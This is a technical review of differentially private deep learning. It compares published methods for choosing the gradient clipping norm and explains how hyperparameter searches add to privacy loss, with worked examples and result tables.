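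1. Run the private optimizer with the noise multiplier set to zero, so that it clips but adds no noise.
2. Train with a range of clipping norms on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and keep all other settings fixed.
3. Choose the smallest C that lowers accuracy only slightly compared with ordinary training. If two values seem equally good, choose the smaller one.

Suppose a model reaches 90.1% accuracy at C = 100 and C = 10, 89.6% at C = 1, and 84% at C = 0.1. The procedure gives C = 1, where the small drop in accuracy suggests that clipping has begun to affect the gradients. A higher C would add noise for little benefit. Tuning the learning rate later usually recovers most of the drop.

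The trainer first picks the largest batch size and number of epochs that the computing budget allows, then tunes the learning rate without privacy, runs ClipSearch, and computes σ for the target ε. After that, the trainer tunes the learning rate again with noise and, if there is time, tries a few values near the chosen C. Because the ClipSearch runs add no noise, they have no privacy guarantee and should use public data that resembles the private records.

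Some training code for language models adds up the loss over all the tokens in a text without dividing by their number, so long texts produce gradients with large norms and no single C suits all texts. Ponomareva and colleagues advise averaging the loss over the tokens that the model has to predict. For models too large to train repeatedly, they suggest tuning a smaller model with a similar architecture and reusing its settings. Li and colleagues did this successfully when moving from smaller to larger GPT-2 models.

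### Where a larger norm works better

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Rehn and colleagues challenged the practice of fixing C. They had to search over C, batch size and learning rate jointly because a badly chosen learning rate can hide the effect of the other two.

Most of their experiments fine-tuned vision transformers, a type of image classifier, in two sizes. ViT-Base has about 85 million parameters and ViT-Tiny about 5 million. Training changed only about 1% of the parameters, namely the scales and offsets in the normalization layers and the final classification layer. The main image datasets were:

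- SUN397, with about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, some much rarer than others.
- Cassava, with about 6,000 photographs of cassava plants in five disease classes, which look very different from the images used in pretraining.
- CIFAR-100, with 50,000 small images spread evenly over 100 classes.

For ViT-Tiny on SUN397, the grid had eight clipping norms from 0.1 to 42, ten batch sizes and eight learning rates, for a total of 640 combinations. On CIFAR-100, the clipping norms ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10. Most runs used DP-Adam for eight epochs, with ε from 0.25 to 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

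The best C was larger when ε was smaller, the pretrained model was weaker or the dataset was harder. On SUN397, the best C for ViT-Tiny was larger under tight privacy than at ε = 8, and at ε = 0.25 it was larger than the best C for ViT-Base. The pattern was the same with LoRA. ViT-Base at ε = 8 was almost equally accurate at every C, with slightly better results at small values, while the best settings for ViT-Tiny at ε = 1 consistently had C near 10.

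This contradicts the usual advice to lower C when privacy is tight. Rehn and colleagues explain the result using the gradient lengths they recorded during training. A noisier run learns less, so examples that would have become easy stay hard and keep producing long gradients. In the expression for C*, the longer gradients outweigh the increase in σ.

ClipSearch runs without noise, so it measures the gradients of a model that learns well. If noise makes the private model's gradients much longer, the C that ClipSearch gives will be too low. Rehn and colleagues expect ClipSearch to work only when the noise leaves the gradients largely unchanged.

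Their clearest figures come from a comparison with automatic clipping, which scales every gradient to about the same length and so behaves like a fixed C close to zero. They tuned the batch size and learning rate for both methods, with ViT-Tiny as the model. The table gives the average of the accuracies for each class:

| Dataset | ε = 0.5, C near zero | ε = 0.5, tuned C | ε = 8, C near zero | ε = 8, tuned C |
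|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Cassava | 60.4% | 63.7% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 84.7% |

At ε = 0.5 the tuned norm gained about three percentage points on the two harder datasets and half a point on CIFAR-100. At ε = 8 the gains were one point or less. The methods' results did not overlap at ε = 0.5 across three runs each, so the gaps there are unlikely to be due to chance. Rehn and colleagues merged the validation images into the training data and measured accuracy on the test images, which slightly favors the method with more settings to choose from. A trainer who cannot test several values of C would also gain less than the table shows.

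There is less evidence outside image classification. Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with LoRA to sort about 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The best C was again larger at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, but the differences in accuracy were small. They suspect the differences would be larger with a harder task or a weaker model.

### What small norms do to hard classes

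Average accuracy hides part of the effect, because clipping does not treat all examples equally. An example that the model already handles well has a short gradient, and one that it gets badly wrong has a long gradient. Rehn and colleagues measure the share of each class's gradients that survives clipping, which they call the retained weight:

w(C) = average of min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) over the examples in the class

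Suppose examples from an easy class have gradients of length 0.5 and those from a hard class have gradients of length 20:

| Clipping norm | Retained weight, easy class | Retained weight, hard class | Contribution of a hard example relative to an easy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 100% | 100% | 40 times |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 20 times |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% | equal |

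Without clipping, the hard example has 40 times as much influence on the model as the easy one. At C = 0.1 their influence is equal, although the model has far more to learn from the hard example. Lowering C further keeps their influence equal. This is why accuracy is flat across very small norms, and why a flat range does not prove that small norms are best.

In experiments on SUN397, small clipping norms reduced the retained weight of the hardest classes much more than that of the easy ones, and the gap widened as privacy tightened. Larger norms recovered accuracy on the hard classes and slightly reduced it on the easy ones. The same thing happened with LoRA, with plain DP-SGD in place of DP-Adam, and when training a WideResNet from scratch.

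How much a small C hurts therefore depends on which errors matter. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to assign diagnoses could get good overall accuracy at C = 0.1 even though the model fails on rare conditions, because most patients have common ones. Averaging the per-class accuracies would reveal the problem.

### Fine-tuning every parameter

When Rehn and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters instead of about 1% of them (50 to 200 times as many), the gradients became much longer. Most were far longer than the usual clipping norms of 0.1 and 1, and longer than the norms of 10 to 42 that had worked best on hard tasks. The best norms were now roughly 40 to 75 for both easy and hard tasks. Tighter privacy now lowered the best norm slightly, because at norms this high the extra noise began to harm training.

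Li and colleagues also trained all the parameters, yet found that a C of 0.1 worked best. The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models, mostly to write text, which is close to what the models had learned in pretraining. Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with a new final layer that started from zero. Li and colleagues compared clipping norms at default settings, while Rehn and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each one. A joint search over clipping norm and learning rate on a fully fine-tuned language model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the learning rate.

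For vision models, the question may matter little in practice. Rehn and colleagues note that private full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and is at best about as accurate as training a small part of the model.

### Evidence against raising the norm

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that raising C does not reliably fix poor private training. It tested two private methods that learn from human preferences, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and doubling or quadrupling C made both substantially worse. The test used a conservative setting that allows only small changes to the model's behaviour, where extra noise is especially harmful.

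The finding that C hardly matters up to 1 is also compatible with the results of Rehn and colleagues, because it describes the flat range, where nearly every gradient is longer than C and the learning rate makes up for any change in C. Whether a value above that range does better depends on the noise and on how much the model still has to learn. For an easy task with a strong pretrained model, a larger value usually does no better, and a default of 1 is fine. For a weak model, rare classes or an ε of 1 or below, the trainer needs to test larger values.

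### A practical order of steps

1. Decide which parameters to train, because this choice changes the gradient lengths more than any other. For text, average the loss over the tokens.
2. Fix ε, δ, the batch size and the number of epochs, and compute σ.
3. Use an update that divides the noisy sum by C, so that the learning rate keeps its meaning when C changes.
4. Run ClipSearch on public data similar to the private data to get a starting value.
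5. On the same public data, train with noise at the starting value, at a tenth of it and at ten times it, and tune the learning rate separately for each. If the highest value wins, go higher. The batch size, the number of steps and σ should match the planned private run, so that the noise has a similar effect.
6. Compare the average of the per-class accuracies as well as the overall accuracy. If two norms are equally good on both, take the smaller.
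7. Train on the private data once, with the chosen C and learning rate.

With three norms and four learning rates, step 5 takes 12 training runs, none of which uses the private records.

Without suitable public data, the trainer has to rely on published results from a similar setting. The values below are starting points, and the last three rest on image classification alone:

| Setting | Starting value for C | Source |
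|---|---|---|
| Language model, all parameters trained with DP-Adam, ε from 3 to 8 | 0.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Language model with LoRA, ε around 7 | 0.1 to 1 | Dadsetan and Rudzicz |
| Strong vision model, about 1% of parameters trained, ε around 8 | 1 | Rehn and colleagues |
| Weak vision model or hard dataset, about 1% of parameters trained, ε of 1 or below | 10 | Rehn and colleagues |
| Vision model, all parameters trained | 40 to 75 | Rehn and colleagues |

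## Methods that set the clipping norm automatically

Searching for a good clipping norm C takes many training runs, and a search on the private records also uses up privacy budget. Skipping the search risks a large loss of accuracy. *Automatic Clipping* reproduces an ImageNet result in which doubling C from its best value cut accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it cut accuracy to 0.1%. Several methods therefore remove C or adjust it during training.

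### Normalization

Bu, Wang and colleagues, who wrote *Automatic Clipping*, replace the usual factor min(1, C/‖g‖) with 1/(‖g‖ + γ), where γ is a small constant. The noisy sum for a batch becomes

Σ gᵢ/(‖gᵢ‖ + γ) + σZ

This method, called AUTO-S, sets γ = 0.01 by default. Every rescaled gradient has a norm below 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, so the privacy accountant gives the same ε as for ordinary DP-SGD. The method takes no other measurements of the private data, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

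AUTO-S changes the lengths of the three gradients in the earlier batch from 0.05, 0.5 and 4 to 0.83, 0.98 and 0.998. Clipping at C = 0.01 and dividing the sum by C would make all three exactly 1. For gradients much shorter than 0.01, both methods multiply the length by about 100. AUTO-S is therefore a smoothed version of clipping at C = 0.01, and it works well where a very small C works well. In the GPT-2 experiments of Li and colleagues, C = 0.1 already shortened every gradient at every step, so their clipping amounted to normalization. In three of the text classification tasks, the same C shortened only about 20 to 60% of the gradients.

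The constant γ preserves some information about gradient length. Suppose two examples give a parameter gradients of 3 and −1. Their true sum is 2, but without γ the rescaled sum is 0, and the model stops learning although it still has errors to fix. With γ = 0.01 the sum is about 0.007, which is still very small. The constant helps more near the end of training, when it lets short gradients shrink toward zero instead of rescaling them to length 1.

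Bu and colleagues prove that, with a positive γ, the gradient of the loss converges to zero at the same asymptotic rate as in ordinary training. The proof assumes that per-example gradients are distributed symmetrically around their average. A few poorly fitted examples with very large gradients would violate that assumption.

For text, Bu and colleagues reused the settings of Li and colleagues and changed only the clipping. The first three rows show the accuracy of RoBERTa-base in percent, and the last shows GPT-2's BLEU score:

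| Task | ε = 3, C = 0.1 | ε = 3, AUTO-S | ε = 8, C = 0.1 | ε = 8, AUTO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 87.4 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 61.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 63.6 |

The differences range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.8. On images, AUTO-S beat ordinary clipping by 0.06 to 0.42 points. Bu and colleagues describe all the image gains as statistically significant, but several of the confidence intervals overlap. The practical benefit is a shorter search, over several learning rates alone instead of a grid of learning rates and five clipping norms. Neither method's accuracy reflects the privacy loss from tuning.

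Li and colleagues' tasks suit small norms. AUTO-S was also the automatic clipping that Rehn and colleagues compared with a tuned C on harder image datasets. The table adds the values of ε between 0.5 and 8 and shows how many percentage points of per-class accuracy AUTO-S lost:

| Dataset | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
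| Cassava | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On Cassava, normalization is clearly and substantially worse than the tuned norm only at ε = 0.5. The two methods' results overlap across the three runs at ε = 1, 4 and 8. At ε = 2 they do not overlap, but the gap is only half a point. On SUN397, which has many rare classes, the tuned norm was better at every ε. Normalization, like any very small C, gives easy and hard examples nearly equal influence. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* similarly objects that AUTO-S gives too much weight to examples with small gradients, and proposes a different way to weight each gradient by its length.

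### Quantile tracking

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, keep ordinary clipping but move C towards a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, usually the median. They developed the method for federated learning, where phones or other devices train on their own data and send model updates to a server. The server then clips each user's whole update. The same procedure works for single examples in DP-SGD:

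1. Each user (or example) in the batch contributes a 1 if its update is no longer than C, and a 0 otherwise.
2. The server adds up these values, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b, and divides by the expected batch size. The result b is a noisy estimate of the share of updates that clipping leaves alone.
3. The server sets C_new = C · exp(−0.2 · (b − 0.5)).

Suppose a batch has 100 users, C is 1, and 70 updates are no longer than 1. Andrew and colleagues recommend setting σ_b to a twentieth of the batch size, which is 5 here. If the noise is +3, b is 0.73 and the new C is exp(−0.046), or about 0.955. Without the noise, it would have been 0.961. If every update were longer than C, C would grow by about 10% per step and reach ten times its starting size in about 25 steps. Starting with a low C is therefore safer than starting with a high one, which adds a lot of noise before C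 comes down.

The count is a second release from the same private data, so it uses part of the budget. Shifting each value to −0.5 or +0.5 means that one user can change the sum by only 0.5. For Gaussian releases in the same step, the values of 1/σ² add up. The noise multiplier for the updates, σ_u, therefore has to satisfy

1/σ² = 1/σ_u² + 1/(2σ_b)²

With σ = 1 and σ_b = 5, the count uses 1% of the budget measured this way, and the noise on the updates rises by only 0.5%. In the restaurant example, with batches of 1,024, the noise would rise by less than 0.01%. With a batch of 20, however, σ_b is 1, so the count uses a quarter of the budget and the updates need 15% more noise.

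Andrew and colleagues compared median clipping with the best of five fixed norms on six federated tasks, and it matched the best fixed norm on five. On the sixth, built from Stack Overflow data, it scored 51.5 against 56.1, because the best fixed norm there was far below the median. The comparison favours the fixed norms, because it doesn't count the privacy loss from searching for the best one. But the experiments used noise multipliers of at most 0.1 with 100 users per round, which is far too little noise for a meaningful ε. Andrew and colleagues estimate that reaching ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁹ would take between 570 and 8,550 users per round from a population of a million.

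Setting C to the median gradient length can clip a minority of examples very heavily. If 90% of the examples have gradients of length 0.05 and the other, harder examples have gradients of length 10, C settles near 0.05 and clipping cuts the longer gradients to 0.5% of their length. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, found that adaptive clipping often shrinks C to tiny values in this way, so they set a lower limit on it. On two image datasets, one of them deliberately unbalanced, the limit raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points over adaptive clipping without the limit, 7 over AUTO-S and 5 over a constant C. The trainer still has to choose the limit.

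Quantile tracking also does not remove clipping bias. According to *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024), the bias is similar to that of clipping with a constant norm.

### Reading the whole distribution

*DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single count with a noisy histogram of gradient lengths. One version of the method sets C at a chosen percentile of the histogram. The other estimates the total squared error from noise and clipping bias for different values of C and picks the C with the lowest total. The clipping bias is only an estimate because the histogram doesn't include gradient directions.

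One example changes one bar of the histogram by 1. Wei and colleagues add noise to its counts with a noise multiplier of 5. If the step's total noise multiplier is 1, the histogram uses 1/25, or 4%, of the privacy budget, so the gradients need about 2% more noise.

Unusually, the paper reports results both with and without counting tuning toward the privacy budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, DC-SGD gained 10.62 points over DP-SGD when the search for C was counted and 0.35 points when it was not. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from avoiding the search rather than from a better C.

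### Following the loss

Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, designed their method for fine-tuning language models across many devices. It uses private data to choose only the starting value of C:

1. In the first round, each selected device trains on its own data and tries several clipping norms with simulated noise. It picks the one whose loss comes closest to the loss without clipping or noise.
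2. The device reports which value on a public list is nearest to its choice. The server adds noise to the counts and starts with the most common value.
3. In later rounds, the server measures the model's loss on public validation data. If the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.63, C falls by the same 10%. If the loss rises, C stays the same.

The histogram replaces the first model update, so it uses one round's share of the privacy budget, out of 200 rounds in the main experiments. The later changes to C use none of the budget, as long as the validation data is really public. Mehmood and colleagues used the benchmarks' own validation sets, which resemble the private data more closely than most trainers can expect. A version that uses a third of the budget to estimate the loss privately did much worse, reaching 55.0% on film reviews at ε = 2, compared with 67.7% for the public version.

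The experiments fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with one billion parameters, across 1,000 simulated users with LoRA and δ = 10⁻⁵. Mehmood and colleagues charged the earlier methods for tuning by training them at ε/3, and let DP-LAC use the full ε. The table shows accuracy at ε = 4:

| Task | Fixed C = 8, no tuning | Best earlier method, tuned at ε/3 | DP-LAC | DP-LAC, starting C from a free search |
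|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63.9% | 68.8% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| QNLI | 57.4% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 71.5% |
| MNLI | 37.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% | 48.4% |

Across seven combinations of task and ε from 2 to 8, DP-LAC was about 4 points more accurate on average than the best earlier method. The 6.6% in the paper's abstract is the relative improvement. DP-LAC did worse only on QNLI at ε = 8, by 0.4 points. All of these models are far less accurate than the non-private ones, which reach 92.3%, 83.2% and 76.6%, and guessing gives about 50% on QNLI.

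The loss rule seems to matter more than the private histogram. When Mehmood and colleagues skipped the histogram and started at C = 8, they got better accuracy in five of the seven cases, including 84.4% on film reviews at ε = 4. Part of the gain may also come from smaller steps. The server adds the averaged updates to the model without a separate learning rate, so lowering C both shortens the steps and reduces the noise. A fixed C with a decaying server learning rate could have a similar effect, but the experiments did not include that setup.

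### Using the room below the norm

The noise is large enough to hide a gradient of length C, but many gradients are shorter, so ordinary clipping leaves some room unused. *SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this room, called the "slack", to send information about gradient lengths.

One method adds a few extra coordinates to each gradient. With five, a gradient of length C/2 gets the values (0, 0, b, C/√5, C/√5), where b lies between 0 and C/√5. Shorter gradients fill more of the coordinates, and a gradient that clipping has shortened fills none. In this example, the extra coordinates add between two and three fifths of C² to the squared length of C²/4, so the total stays below C². The training code then sums the extended gradients and adds noise as usual. The last five coordinates of the sum show roughly how many gradients are shorter than C/5, 2C/5 and so on. In a batch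 of 1,024 at σ = 1.2, the noise in each count would be only about 0.3% of the batch size.

The method then adjusts C by comparing the share of unclipped gradients with a target. Unlike a fixed median target, this target changes with the share of gradients close to zero, so that many tiny gradients late in training do not keep lowering C.

No extended gradient is longer than C, so Zou and colleagues get the same ε as DP-SGD with the same settings. However, the extra coordinates reduce the protection of examples with short gradients, which is normally better than the worst case covered by the stated ε. In the case above, they lengthen the example's contribution from 0.5C to between 0.81C and 0.92C, which removes much of that additional protection.

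Zou and colleagues compared the methods at equal privacy budgets, and SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting. It was also less sensitive to the starting C. According to a news report, Sina's *ICML 2026 Spotlight* (2026), they ran a grid search over the same settings for each method, dataset and budget. This makes the ranking fair, but it does not show how SlaClip would compare if each method's search counted against its privacy budget. A method that is less sensitive to its starting value should have an advantage in that comparison.

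### When automation beats a tuned constant

Automation is most useful when the trainer has no public data similar to the private records. With such data, the search for C uses computation but no privacy budget, and automatic methods improve little, if at all, on a tuned constant. In that setting, DC-SGD's advantage was only 0.35 points, median clipping at best matched the constant, and AUTO-S did worse on hard datasets.

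Without public data, automatic methods look much better when the baseline's search counts against its privacy budget, but that comparison omits the option of using a published default without searching. In the experiments of Mehmood and colleagues, DP-SGD averaged 60.1% over the seven cases with an untuned C = 8 and the full ε, and 61.1% with a tuned C at ε/3. Because the search had a net gain of only one percentage point, a fair test of an automatic method should include the untuned default at the full budget.

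AUTO-S is a sensible default for a strong pretrained model, a fairly balanced task and an ε between about 3 and 8. In these conditions it loses little performance and removes the need to tune C. At an ε of 1 or below, or when rare classes matter, tuning C on public data is better. Without public data, quantile tracking with a lower limit on C is the best-supported choice, though the evidence for the limit comes from small image datasets.

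Quantile tracking also suits setups with many clipping norms. Some methods clip each layer separately, which saves memory and time but can require dozens of norms, too many to tune by hand in practice. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) found that per-layer clipping with constant norms tends to do worse than using a single norm for the whole gradient, while adaptive per-layer norms match or beat the single norm.

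None of these methods chooses the learning rate. With plain DP-SGD, AUTO-S makes that choice more important because the learning rate alone sets the length of each step. Mehmood and colleagues fixed the learning rate in advance so that choosing it would not use any of the privacy budget. A trainer who tunes it on the private records must include that search in the privacy accounting, whichever method sets C.

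## The privacy cost of tuning the parameters

A privacy accountant computes ε for one training run. A trainer who tries 20 learning rates on the private records and releases the best model has used those records 20 times. Choosing among the runs can reveal more about the records than any single run would.

### How the choice of a run reveals a record

Suppose a clinic compares two learning rates by training without noise and counting how many patients each model classifies correctly. Among the first 100 patients the models tie at 90, and the clinic breaks ties in favour of the lower rate. Patient 101 is unusual, and only the model with the higher rate classifies that patient correctly. The clinic picks the higher rate, trains its final model with it at ε = 1, and publishes the rate and the model. An attacker who knows the other 100 records can repeat the comparison on them and conclude with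 certainty that patient 101 is in the data, whatever the ε of the final run.

*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows a similar effect with a simple classifier trained on 40 points. The classifier's one hyperparameter sets how heavily training penalizes errors. On the original data, raising it only hurt accuracy, but after Papernot and Steinke added eight outliers, the best value was around 8.

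Adding noise to every trial run keeps an attacker from being certain that a record was in the data, but the choice of which model to release can still leak information. Suppose each run has ε = 1 and δ = 0 and produces either a good or a poor model. A run is poor 73% of the time with the target's record in the data and 27% of the time without it, a ratio of e. The trainer does 20 runs and releases the best model, so the released model is poor only if all 20 are. That happens with probability 0.19% if the record is in the data and about 4 in a trillion if it is not. The ratio is now e²⁰, so the whole procedure has an ε of 20, even though the attacker sees only one model. Papernot and Steinke use this construction to prove that releasing the best of k runs can have k times the ε of a single run. This is a worst case, and even then, with the record in the data, the released model is poor in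 only about one search in 500.

### Charging for 20 runs

The simplest valid accounting treats all 20 models as if the trainer had released them. If each run has ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, adding up the parameters gives a total of ε = 60 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Gaussian accounting gives a much lower figure. If each run behaves like one Gaussian release, ε = 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 0.72. Repeating a release k times multiplies μ by √k, so 20 runs have μ = 3.2, or ε ≈ 18 at the same δ. To keep the whole search within ε = 3, the trainer would have to lower each run to ε ≈ 0.57, which takes 4.5 times as much noise, and few models would still learn enough to make the search worthwhile.

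### Releasing the best of a random number of runs

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found a far cheaper method:

1. List the candidate settings and give every run the same ε and δ.
2. Draw the number of runs K at random from a fixed distribution.
3. For each run, pick a setting from the list at random and train with DP.
4. Release the best model and its settings. Keep K and all the other models secret.

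If each run has δ = 0 and K follows a geometric distribution, the whole search satisfies 3ε-differential privacy, however many runs it takes on average. Papernot and Steinke generalized this to (2 + s)ε, where s sets the shape of the distribution of K. The geometric distribution has s = 1, and the logarithmic distribution has s = 0, which gives 2ε. Liu and Talwar also proved that no general method for finding good settings can avoid a factor of about two.

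Choosing K at random helps because a poor released model may only mean that K was small. In the example above, if K is geometric with a mean of 20, the released model is poor 12% of the time with the record and 1.8% of the time without it, so the ratio falls from e²⁰ to about e^1.9.

DP-SGD needs a version with δ above zero, which Papernot and Steinke derived using Rényi DP. For a run with ρ = μ²/2, the total at a large enough order α is

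ρ(α − 1) + ln E[K]/(α − 1) + 2(1 + s) · √(ρ · ln(1/γ)) − sρ

Here E[K] is the mean number of runs, and γ is the distribution's second parameter, set by s and the mean. For a mean of 20 runs at ε = 3 each, the first two terms and the conversion to δ = 10⁻⁵ add up to about 3.5. With the logarithmic distribution, γ is 0.011 and the third term adds 2.2.

| Accounting for runs at ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Total ε | Total δ |
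|---|---|---|
| 20 runs, adding up ε and δ | 60 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 runs, Gaussian composition | 18 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Random number, geometric, mean 20 | 6.7 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Random number, logarithmic, mean 20 | 5.6 | 10⁻⁵ |

To finish at ε = 3 with the logarithmic distribution, each run would need an ε of about 1.5 and 1.8 times the noise.

The method can be unreliable because many searches stop early. With the logarithmic distribution and a mean of 20, 22% of searches stop after one run, and about half stop after five or fewer. If the list has 20 settings, the search tries the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 51% for the geometric distribution. Papernot and Steinke encountered this problem and also analysed the Poisson distribution, which rarely gives such short searches. It did best when they tuned the learning rate of a small classifier of handwritten digits.

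The theorem also requires the trainer to pick settings without looking at earlier results. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that many trainers use Bayesian optimization, where each trial depends on the ones before it. For a small search, plain composition has the advantage of allowing such dependence and fixing the number of runs. Three runs at ε = 3 give a total ε of about 5.7, roughly the same as a random search with a mean of 20 runs. *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2022) found that standard composition beats more advanced techniques in many settings.

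None of these figures covers the validation data. If the trainer scores the models on held-out private records, the noise in DP-SGD does not protect those records, and a single one can change which model is chosen. The trainer then needs to add noise to the scores as well.

### Searching over epsilon itself

Trainers often want the smallest ε that reaches a given accuracy, but the theorem above requires the same ε for every run. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) removes that condition. With its method, the privacy loss of the whole search is roughly twice the ε of the released run, even if the search also considered runs with a larger ε. If a trainer tries ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and releases the model from ε = 1, the total privacy loss is about 2. The older approach, which starts low and doubles ε until the model is good enough, can lead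 to a privacy loss of up to four times the smallest sufficient ε.

The privacy loss depends on which run the search selects, so the trainer can promise only the worst case beforehand, about 16 in this example. The method also becomes less precise as the number of settings grows when it tests whether a setting meets a fixed threshold. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) calculates that the gap between the success rates the method accepts and those it rejects grows in proportion to the number of settings.

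### Cheaper searches

Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) tune on a random subset of the private data, such as 10%, then scale up the learning rate for training on the full dataset. Twenty trials on a tenth of the data take about as much computation as two full runs. They also reveal less about the dataset, because most records never enter the search. By the standard rule for random sampling, a search with ε = 1 on the subset has an ε of about 0.16 for the whole dataset. The reduction is proportionally smaller at higher values, and a search with ε = 5.6 on the subset still has an ε of about 3.3 for the whole dataset. The settings also have to work on the full dataset, even though they were chosen on a smaller one where the noise is larger relative to the signal.

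Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *DP-RAFT*, shorten the search with a linear scaling rule. They train only the final layer of an image classifier, using the whole dataset in every step and C = 1, so only the learning rate η and the number of steps T remain to be chosen. They found that the best value of η × T grows linearly with ε, and that how the product is divided between η and T matters little. On CIFAR-100, with η × T = 5, accuracy was 70.2% with a learning rate of 0.5 for 10 steps and 71.2% with 0.1 for 50 steps.

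Their explanation is that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor leaves its predictions unchanged. A larger product of learning rate and number of steps lets the weights grow, so the same noise changes their direction less. More steps require more noise per step, but the noise grows more slowly than the product.

The rule lets a trainer search at a tiny ε and extrapolate to the full budget. Ten trials at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ use about 15% of a total budget of ε = 1, measured in μ², so the final run needs only 8% more noise. But the slope differed between two pretrained models, so the trainer has to measure it for each model. The evidence for the rule also comes mainly from image classifiers with a single trained layer.

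*Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* adapts methods that set the learning rate automatically, so there is less to tune.

### Borrowing settings from another dataset

The main way to avoid this privacy loss is to tune on public data, or on a different dataset, and fix the settings before using the private records. Li and colleagues reused their restaurant settings on other text tasks, so the stated ε for those tasks needed no correction. The stated ε for the restaurant models covers only one run, not the search that chose its settings.

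The best clipping norm differs between tasks, as Rehn and colleagues showed, and so does the best choice of layers to train. Cattan and colleagues fine-tuned only the first and last layers of an image classifier at ε = 2 and reached 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.7% when they trained the whole model. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, training the whole model was slightly better, at 96.7% compared with 96.4%. Cattan and colleagues conclude that private fine-tuning needs its own hyperparameter search.

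Settings chosen on public data can still come close to the best ones. Panda and colleagues compared four pretrained models on four image tasks at ε = 0.1. The model with the highest public ImageNet accuracy was the best on only one task, but it was less than a point behind on the other three. On one of those three, the worst model was 14 points behind the best. A public search is therefore good at ruling out bad settings, and a trainer who wants another point or two can use a little of the privacy budget for a few runs near the values it finds.

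### What audits of tuning find

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, asked whether tuning leaks as much as the theorems allow. They showed that selection in general can come close, by constructing a procedure with ε = 1 for which the theorem gives an upper bound of 3 on ε after selection and the true value is 2.96.

One attack on the random-number tuning method for DP-SGD used training runs at ε = 4. The proven ε for the whole tuning process was 6.79. The attacker saw every training update and could insert a gradient.

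| Attacked search | ε found by the audit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training data and validation | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| No other training data, selection score under the attacker's control | 4.3 to 4.7 |

The second row exceeds 4, so the ε of one run does not cover a tuned model. Showing this required an attacker with unrealistic powers, and even that attacker's result was well below 6.79. Xiang and colleagues then proved a smaller total for DP-SGD, so part of the gap came from a loose bound. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that recovers only half of one run's ε would probably miss a modest extra leak.

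Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, tested a more realistic attacker who sees only the final model. They fine-tuned image classifiers with DP, choosing the hyperparameters for some on the training records and for others on separate data from the same population. Membership inference was not significantly more successful against the first group. Both results suggest that the extra leakage is small in practice when the trial runs are private. Neither shows that it is safe to tune without noise, as the clinic did.

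### What papers report

Most papers leave tuning out of the reported ε. Pradhan and colleagues note that state-of-the-art results usually ignore its privacy cost, and Xiang and colleagues say it is common to tune exhaustively but count only the cost of a single run. Panda and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the same as without privacy, but this is the best result from a grid search. A few papers count at least part of the search. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reserves half of μ for choosing the learning rate privately and fixes all other settings in advance. Since squared values of μ add up, the final run keeps 87% of μ and needs about 15% more noise than it would with all of μ.

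The argument for leaving tuning out is that these papers compare algorithms. Their benchmarks are public, so nobody's privacy is at stake, and the privacy loss from a search depends on how many settings the researchers happened to try. Comparing each algorithm at its best setting keeps that loss from affecting the comparison. It also shows what a trainer could achieve with good settings from elsewhere.

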